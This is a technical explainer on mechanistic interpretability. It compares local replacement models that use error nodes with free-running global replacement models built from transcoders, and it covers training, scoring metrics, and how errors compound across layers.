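# Local replacement models with error nodes and global replacement models

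## Features, transcoders and the two kinds of replacement model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside the network. One of its methods is to build a replacement model, a version of a language model in which researchers have replaced the parts that are hardest to interpret with parts that people can interpret more easily. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave the method its present form in *Circuit Tracing*. They call the network they want to explain the underlying model. They replace its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with learned dictionaries of features, units that are active on few inputs and that often match a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames.

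Replacement models come in two kinds. A global replacement model runs on its own on any text, and its output differs somewhat from the underlying model's. A local replacement model is built for a single prompt and matches the underlying model exactly on that prompt.

### The transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Because layers add and do not overwrite, researchers speak of a residual stream: one running vector per token position, to which every layer adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

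$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to the input of a later one.

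Attention heads carry information between token positions. A head first computes an attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position takes from itself and from earlier positions. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by fixed matrices and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the input, but once the pattern is fixed, the rest is linear, so doubling the vector at a source position doubles its contribution.

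The MLP works on one position at a time. In its textbook form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the vector to a greater width, $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The entries that come out of $\sigma$ are the MLP's neurons.

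Transformers also have a normalization step before each component reads the residual stream. This step divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector itself, called the normalization denominator. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that for a fixed input, the step is close to multiplication by a constant, since neighbouring weights can absorb the rest of it. The MLPs, attention patterns and normalization denominators are thus a transformer's three sources of nonlinearity. Dictionaries of features replace only the MLPs, and the two kinds of replacement model differ in how they treat the attention patterns and denominators.

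### From neurons to sparse features

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units for an explanation. This is usually attributed to superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions must then overlap, so reading off one feature picks up some of the others. This interference is manageable as long as few features are present at once. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because Shi and colleagues point out that they also arise when feature directions are perfectly orthogonal but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Neurons are also seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to say which of them are in use on a given input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

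A sparse dictionary re-expresses such a dense vector in a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give one formula for the whole family. From a vector $h$ inside the model, the dictionary computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $f$ keeps these activations from going negative. The vector $\tilde{h}'$ is the dictionary's estimate of a target vector $h'$. The vector $z$ is often at least 32 times as wide as $h$. Training minimizes the distance between the estimate and the target while keeping the number of active features low, usually with a penalty on the magnitude of $z$. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it becomes active,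 and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which determines what it adds to the output. To interpret a feature, researchers run the dictionary over a large body of text and look for what the passages that activate the feature most strongly have in common.

A dictionary trained to reconstruct the same vector it reads is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features with neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. With SAEs, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs because their circuits also included error terms, which are coarse, high-dimensional remainders with no counterpart among neurons.

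### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present at one place in the network, but not how an MLP turns its input features into its output features. Circuit analysis needs the latter, because a circuit is a subgraph of units and connections that accounts for some behaviour of the model. Ameisen and colleagues call SAEs suboptimal for circuit analysis because "they decompose representations rather than computations".

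Dunefsky and colleagues spell out the trouble. Suppose that one SAE reads the vector before an MLP and another reads the vector after it. A feature of the first SAE is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an exact account of its effect on a later feature would have to go through all of them. Researchers can estimate the effect on one input with a gradient. If $z$ is the earlier feature's activation, $z'$ the later one's and $y$ the activation of the MLP between them, the estimate is

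$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor changes from input to input, so the result holds for only one input. For example, an experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature on a particular sentence. It would not show whether English surnames also drive that later feature, or whether the Polish feature can be active elsewhere without driving it.

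A transcoder avoids the problem by changing the target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that it stands in for the computation itself:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of feature activations and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. A dictionary of this kind is called a per-layer transcoder because it serves one layer. With a transcoder in every layer, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position, is the activation of $i$ times the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector with $j$'s encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input, since the trained weights fix the dot product.

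In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a transcoder contains a ReLU, just as many MLPs do. They argue that replacing the MLP still helps, because the transcoder's ReLU acts on units that people can interpret, while every signal in an MLP has to pass through neurons that people can't. When a transcoder feature is active, the ReLU leaves the sum of its inputs unchanged, so each input's contribution can be calculated. Transcoder features also seem to be no harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, though the difference means little with samples of that size.

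Per-layer transcoders have an awkward habit of repeating themselves. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and each layer's dictionary then needs its own feature for it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. Their remedy is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the estimate of the MLP output there:

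$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. All layers train together to minimize the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders but $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so its size grows roughly with the square of the depth. With a CLT, the seven Copenhagen steps collapse into features at layer 1, but the causal structure differs from that of the underlying model. If the underlying model does pass the signal along step by step, the CLT does not show this.

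Whether MLPs need a learned dictionary is again an open question. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) confirms this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, for neurons that were only pruned. But when a single linear map was trained on the pruned MLP's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the MLP output was still clearly worse. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour. This weakens the argument for transcoders based on how well they fit, so the argument has to depend more on how readable their features are.

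### Two ways to put the dictionaries into the model

A global replacement model replaces the MLP outputs in every layer at once with the transcoders' estimates, while attention and normalization run as usual. Each encoder then reads a residual stream that earlier estimates have altered. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this arrangement "error-propagating" and distinguishes it from two less demanding ones. In the "clean-input" arrangement, every encoder reads the original model's residual stream, and in the "single-layer" arrangement, only one MLP is replaced at a time. A substitute that replicated every MLP perfectly would score about the same under all three. Existing substitutes do not, and their errors can build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched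 the original model's in only about half of the test cases.

To build a local replacement model, researchers first run the underlying model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. They hold the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values and add an error term to each transcoder estimate, equal to the true MLP output minus the estimate. Every activation and logit then matches the underlying model on that prompt. Since the remaining operations between features are linear, the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph displays these contributions, with a separate node for each error term. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to a model that generates images, where the match holds up to floating-point error on the recorded prompt and generation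 step.

A local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, but its error terms and frozen values are specific to one prompt and are wrong for the next. The exact match is also no evidence that the features are good, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Even a transcoder that output only zeros would give an exact match, with the error terms supplying every MLP output in full. A global replacement model has no error terms, so when it predicts the right token, the features and the original attention layers were enough to produce it. But it often predicts the wrong token, and an explanation of its behaviour then describes a different network from the original. Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as an object whose units and connections are interpretable and hold on all inputs, and they concede that their own graphs are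 valid only locally.

### How error nodes and transcoder circuits came together

Error terms predate replacement models. In March 2024, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, which is true by definition: $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$. They then treated both the features and the errors as nodes in the model's own computation graph, so that they could attribute part of a behaviour to "components not yet captured". The errors made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variance, but removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. Removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did less damage. Marks and colleagues also found that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested that this share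 could measure a dictionary's quality.

Their graphs still relied on gradient approximations to get through the MLPs. Ge and colleagues removed the need for these approximations in May 2024 by combining SAEs with transcoders in GPT-2 Small. Under fixed attention scores, every connection in their graph is linear, and tracing a circuit takes only one forward and one backward pass. They took the opposite view of errors, calling them "uninterpretable leaf nodes" (leaf nodes receive no input from other nodes) and detaching them as the first step of the analysis, even though errors were known to help the model's performance. They can still compute how much of an output the remaining graph accounts for by adding up the attribution scores of its leaf nodes.

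Dunefsky and colleagues followed in June 2024 with transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They credit earlier work with the idea, but they added a systematic comparison with SAEs and a way of building circuits in which the input-dependent part is separate from the rest.

Ameisen and colleagues combined these lines of work in March 2025. They used the tracing method of Dunefsky and colleagues almost unchanged, but extended it to cross-layer transcoders and restored the error nodes. They applied it to their 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. Hanna and colleagues later released an open-source implementation that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. It supports cross-layer transcoders but is mainly meant for per-layer transcoders, which require less compute.

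### Other meanings of "global"

The terminology is not yet standard. Ameisen and colleagues call the global, free-running version "the replacement model". They use "global" in a different sense in "global weights", which are connection strengths between features that do not depend on the prompt. The simplest of these is the virtual weight, the dot product of decoder and encoder vectors described above, summed for a CLT over the layers in between. Global weights are properties of the trained dictionary, so computing them does not require running a model, and they do not change when the global replacement model scores poorly on some text.

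Ge and colleagues draw a further distinction between local and global circuits. A local circuit explains why one intermediate feature is active, while a global circuit explains the output end to end. Both kinds can come from a single prompt. In the software of Hanna and colleagues, a `ReplacementModel` object holds a model together with its transcoders, and the same object is used for attribution on one prompt and for interventions on any other.

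## Building a global replacement model and scoring it

To build a global replacement model, researchers train transcoders on activations recorded from the underlying model, then run that model with the transcoders in place of its MLPs. Errors can build up from layer to layer, so the resulting model can predict text poorly even when each transcoder copies its MLP closely. Researchers therefore score the copying and the prediction separately.

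### Training on recorded activations

To collect training data, researchers run the underlying model on a large body of text and record the inputs and outputs of every MLP at every token. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for the largest CLT on their 18-layer model and about 16 billion for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They shuffled the tokens because training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the recordings for 300 million tokens took up about 20 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 4 terabytes by compressing the values and storing them at lower precision, although the lower precision introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent.

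Training then adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimize a loss with two parts. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The penalty in the per-layer transcoder loss given earlier keeps growing with the activation instead. The decoder's length is in the formula because training could otherwise escape the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

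### Choosing the dictionaries

In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But CLTs take more compute to train because of their extra decoders. With equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, replicated the work on open models. They compared the two kinds on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, which gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features per layer. The CLTs still did better, but not dramatically.

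The compute needed to train a CLT rises steeply with the size of the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the open model Gemma 2 2B, and that one with 5 million features would take 3,844 hours for the 9B version. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. To save compute, they started each CLT from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained and left out features that duplicated earlier-layer ones. By skipping the decoders of inactive features and making other savings, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers in 17 hours on eight H100s.

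A larger dictionary reconstructs the MLPs better, but its features are narrower. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues measured how features split in larger dictionaries by training transcoders of different sizes on a four-layer language model. Of the features in a per-layer dictionary of about 4,000, 57 percent had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Some of the features a larger dictionary adds are therefore finer divisions of features the smaller one already had.

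Researchers set the sparsity largely by judgement, usually measuring it by L0, the average number of features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because this gave graphs they could interpret. For attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then removing the least important ones. Training directly to the final sparsity gave worse graphs.

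Some transcoders also have a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its estimated output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

A transcoder's skip connection is meant to handle the part of an MLP's computation that is close to linear, leaving the rest to the features. McDougall and colleagues released their transcoders with and without skip connections. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity but did not raise the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the input tokens through features. They suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, skip connections seemed to help somewhat.

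### Running the model without its MLPs

With the dictionaries trained, the replacement model runs like any transformer. It embeds the tokens, and at each layer $\ell$ it computes

$$\tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} = \tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(\tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \tilde{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{mid}}\right)$$

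$$\tilde{x}^{\ell+1}_{\text{pre}} = \tilde{x}^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{a}^{\ell'}$$

The tilde marks values from the replacement model's own run. The attention heads compute their patterns from the current residual stream, the encoder reads the result, and the sum of decoder outputs replaces the MLP output. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only the term $\ell' = \ell$. The model also recomputes every normalization denominator. After the last layer, the original final matrix produces the logits.

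This calculation uses no values from a run of the underlying model on the same text, so earlier estimates change the residual stream both directly and through the attention patterns computed from it. As a result, the encoders receive inputs unlike those in their training data.

### What the scores measure

Reconstruction error is the easiest score to compute, since it needs only the recordings. A common form is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

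$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

Here $t$ runs over tokens and $\bar{y}$ is the average MLP output. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and a transcoder that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1. On a normalized error of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model scored about 11.5 percent with 88 active features per token, and their largest for Haiku scored 21.7 percent with 235. An error figure means little without the number of active features, because a dictionary that may use more features at once can nearly always reconstruct better.

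An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. In the image model that *DifFRACT* examines, the normalized errors of the transcoders that process image tokens range from 0.04 to 0.30, while those for text tokens stay between 0.001 and 0.011. Reconstruction error has a more basic weakness, which is that it weights every part of the MLP output by its size. A large component with no effect on later layers therefore counts more than a small one that determines the next token.

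The other common scores are based on the assembled model's predictions. Loss increase is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the next token in the text. The loss measures predictions against the text, not against the underlying model's predictions, so a replacement that made quite different mistakes from the underlying model would show no increase if its average loss were the same.

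Loss figures are also hard to interpret, because a small increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq and colleagues convert them into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training that the underlying model had completed when it had the same loss. Their four-layer model finished training at a loss of 2.71. A version rebuilt with their own method, which splits up the weight matrices instead of using transcoders, had a loss of 2.84 under one setting. The underlying model had reached that loss after 27 percent of its training. A loss of 3.02 corresponded to 8 percent. They cite an earlier result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features recovered only 10 percent.

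Another way to interpret a replacement model's loss is to compare it with the loss of the original model with its MLPs removed. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) makes this comparison for a language model that predicts cell types from gene data. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gave a loss somewhat higher than the original model's but far lower than the loss without MLPs.

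The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models directly. If the underlying model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the replacement model gives it $q(v)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so unlike loss increase, it detects a replacement model that matches the original's loss but makes different errors. But researchers usually report an average over many tokens, which could come from small differences on every token or complete failures on a few.

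Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which the original and replacement models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand but leaves out everything below first place. A replacement model can agree with the original on the top token while giving it a much lower probability, or disagree because a tiny shift reversed the order of two close candidates.

### The 50 percent result

The best-known score for a global replacement model is the 50 percent top-1 agreement that the largest CLT for the 18-layer model reached. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

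The choice of prompts affects how to read this number. Ameisen and colleagues drew short passages at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only passages where the underlying model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. One passage ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

The limit on confidence removes what Ameisen and colleagues call "boring" tokens, which the model predicts easily. Ordinary text contains many of these, so agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher than 50 percent. Because the test also uses only prompts that the underlying model gets right, agreeing with that model means giving the correct answer. Any competent language model would therefore score fairly well, even one with no connection to the original. The test can't measure whether the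 replacement model also reproduces the underlying model's mistakes, which would be better evidence that it works in a similar way.

### Replacing one layer and replacing all of them

The 11.5 percent error is compatible with a match in only half of cases because the error describes each layer under ideal conditions, while the match depends on all layers at once. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders separately for each of their model's four layers. Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Inserting all four transcoders together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, which is roughly the sum of the separate increases or somewhat more. Larger models have many more layers, so a good score for replacing a single layer is weak evidence of how well the full replacement model will perform.

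A replacement model's performance also depends on which layers researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests this on a transformer that classifies images. Performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only the last few MLPs, but fell when they replaced every MLP at every token position. CLTs and per-layer transcoders gave similar results. The early layers, which process individual patches of the image, seem the hardest to replace.

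When only one component is replaced, the choice of score may not matter much. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports replacing single weight matrices in GPT-2 Small and three Qwen2.5 models. The competing methods ranked in the same order by error in the matrix's output, KL divergence of the whole model, and increase in loss.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

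Reconstruction quality and prediction quality can diverge when the whole model is replaced. The clearest example is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski (October 2026). They kept the most active neurons at each token, typically between 32 and 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero, instead of learning new features. They counted positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate features because the two respond to different inputs. They used the MLP's own output weights as the decoder.

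On Gemma 3 4B, this worked badly at first. The KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, so that the pruned MLP was a worse estimate than a constant. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that this comes from an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. They then added one trained linear map per layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

Here $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP, and $W_{\text{recon}}$ starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. The map does not make the neurons harder to interpret, because it only gives each one a new fixed output direction. They trained the map on a combination of FVU and KL divergence. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher. Adding a skip connection and a further correction for each neuron narrowed the FVU gap but did not improve the KL divergence. The KL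 divergence was also lower than the transcoders' in the other models they tried.

The comparison isn't quite even, though. The linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, the same metric on which the neurons scored better, whereas transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training objective.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because it uses no trained correction. It compares the Jacobian of an MLP with that of its substitute. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes as each input changes slightly. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoders did. At layer 22, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features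 that closely copied a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found such "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron, in all 13 open transcoders they examined. Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but made up around half of the active features in the later layers of many models. They were also the most reproducible. In most configurations, they made up most of the features shared by two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. One dictionary with a million features shared only about 22,000 with the other transcoder in its pair, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer.

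Transcoders keep some advantages over neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range of activations. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific phrases. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the feature or neuron that best detected each pair and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the pair. It did in 75.6 percent of cases for Gemma's transcoders and in almost none for its neurons. The main results cover only per-layer transcoders on models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how far they extend to CLTs.

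### Training on the whole model's output

If good reconstruction does not guarantee good predictions, an obvious remedy is to train transcoders on the predictions. McDougall and colleagues do this in a short finetuning phase for some of their dictionaries, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + 10^{-8}}$$

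MSE is the reconstruction error, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the predictions get. The factor $\alpha$ continually rescales the KL divergence to the size of the reconstruction error, so that a given $\beta$ gives the predictions the same relative weight for every layer and dictionary.

This kind of training improves the predictions but doesn't seem to improve the explanations. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that, on GPT-2, it lowered the replacement model's KL divergence without raising the replacement score. When Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score directly, training became unstable.

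Bushnaq and colleagues went further and trained transcoders on KL divergence alone. They trained some in the error-propagating arrangement, on inputs that earlier transcoders had altered, and others in the clean-input arrangement, on original inputs. Under their own training conditions, the best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by only 0.32 and 0.18 respectively. When the researchers swapped the conditions, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2 for the transcoders trained on altered inputs and by about 2.9 to 3.5 for those trained on original inputs. The transcoders had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors instead of copying their MLPs, so a low KL divergence doesn't prove that a copy is faithful either.

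Training on predictions also produced worse features. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one passage that did not activate a feature, transcoders trained on predictions did worse than those trained on reconstruction. Their features also varied more between training runs. For per-layer transcoders, the average similarity between a feature and its closest match in a second run was 0.81 with training on reconstruction and 0.44 with training on predictions. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs to reproduce every layer's MLP output, not only the final prediction, partly hoping this would keep the replacement model's mechanisms closer to the original's.

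## Why errors grow when every layer is replaced at once

In a global replacement model, every transcoder after the first reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have altered, then adds its own error. The final deviation depends on the size and direction of these errors and on how later layers change them.

### The error recursion

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$ of the underlying model on some text, and let $\tilde{x}^{\ell}$ be the corresponding vector in the global replacement model. Their difference, $e^{\ell} = \tilde{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}$, is the deviation. Suppose for now that there is no attention, so that each layer of the underlying model adds an MLP output $M_\ell(x^{\ell})$ and each layer of the replacement model adds a transcoder output $T_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell})$. Then

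$$e^{\ell+1} = e^{\ell} + T_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - M_\ell(x^{\ell})$$

Adding and subtracting $T_\ell(x^{\ell})$, the transcoder's output on the true activations, gives

$$e^{\ell+1} = e^{\ell} + \underbrace{T_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - T_\ell(x^{\ell})}_{\text{response to the deviation}} + \underbrace{T_\ell(x^{\ell}) - M_\ell(x^{\ell})}_{\text{fresh error } d^{\ell}}$$

The fresh error is what ordinary transcoder training minimizes. It equals the error term of a local replacement model with the sign reversed. For a small deviation, the response is approximately $J^{\ell}e^{\ell}$, where $J^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, so

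$$e^{\ell+1} \approx (I + J^{\ell})\,e^{\ell} + d^{\ell}$$

Attention heads also respond to the deviation and carry part of it to other token positions. The same formula still applies if $e$ stands for the deviations at all positions together and $J^{\ell}$ for the response of the whole layer, including attention and normalization.

Both models start from the same embeddings, so the deviation is zero at the first layer. Applying the formula repeatedly over $L$ layers gives

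$$e^{L+1} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} (I + J^{L})(I + J^{L-1})\cdots(I + J^{k+1})\,d^{k}$$

Each new error passes through every later layer before it reaches the output. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual stream, which carries a deviation forward unchanged unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Unfamiliar inputs add to the problem. The difference between the two layers' outputs also splits in another way:

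$$T_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - M_\ell(x^{\ell}) = \big[M_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - M_\ell(x^{\ell})\big] + \big[T_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - M_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell})\big]$$

The left bracket is the change in the original MLP's output that the altered input would have caused. The right bracket is the transcoder's error on that altered input, which can be larger than its error on true activations. Ameisen and colleagues call such inputs "off-distribution" because they trained their CLTs only on activations from the underlying model. A transcoder can match an MLP closely on those activations and still respond differently when they shift. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured low similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that this happens in practice.

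The formula also assumes that the transcoder responds smoothly. A JumpReLU feature just below its threshold contributes nothing, but a slight shift in the input can make its activation jump from zero to the threshold value. The deviation can then jump too, even though the formula predicts a small change.

### A two-layer example

A network whose residual stream is a single number shows the effect. Its first layer computes $0.5x$, its second computes $x - 0.5$, and each adds its result to its input. The transcoders that replace them compute $0.4x$ and $0.6x$. With an input of 1, the true network produces $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ after layer one and $1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5$ after layer two. The replacement model produces $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ after layer one and $1.4 + 0.84 = 2.24$ after layer two.

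Each transcoder has a fresh error of 0.1. The first outputs 0.4 where the layer outputs 0.5, and the second would output 0.9 on the true activation of 1.5, where the layer outputs 1.0. Yet the final gap is 0.26, which is more than the sum of the two errors, because the first error also passes through layer two and grows there:

$$(1 + 0.6)\times(-0.1) + (-0.1) = -0.26$$

The same network shows how the three testing arrangements from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* differ:

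| What the transcoders replace | Output | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50 | 0 |
| Layer one only | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Layer two only | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| Both layers, each reading the true activations | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Both layers, running freely | 2.24 | 0.26 |

The gap also depends on how steeply the second transcoder responds to its input. A transcoder that computed $1.2x - 0.9$ would have the same fresh error on the true activation, since it also outputs 0.9 there, but it would multiply the inherited error by 2.2 instead of 1.6, making the gap 0.32. The two transcoders would get the same result in a test on true activations alone.

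The transcoders can close the gap in the final output without copying either layer. If the second transcoder computed about $0.786x$, it would turn the altered input of 1.4 into 1.1, and the final output would be 2.5. On the true activation, however, it would output 1.18 where the real layer outputs 1.0. Transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on altered inputs compensated for earlier errors in this way.

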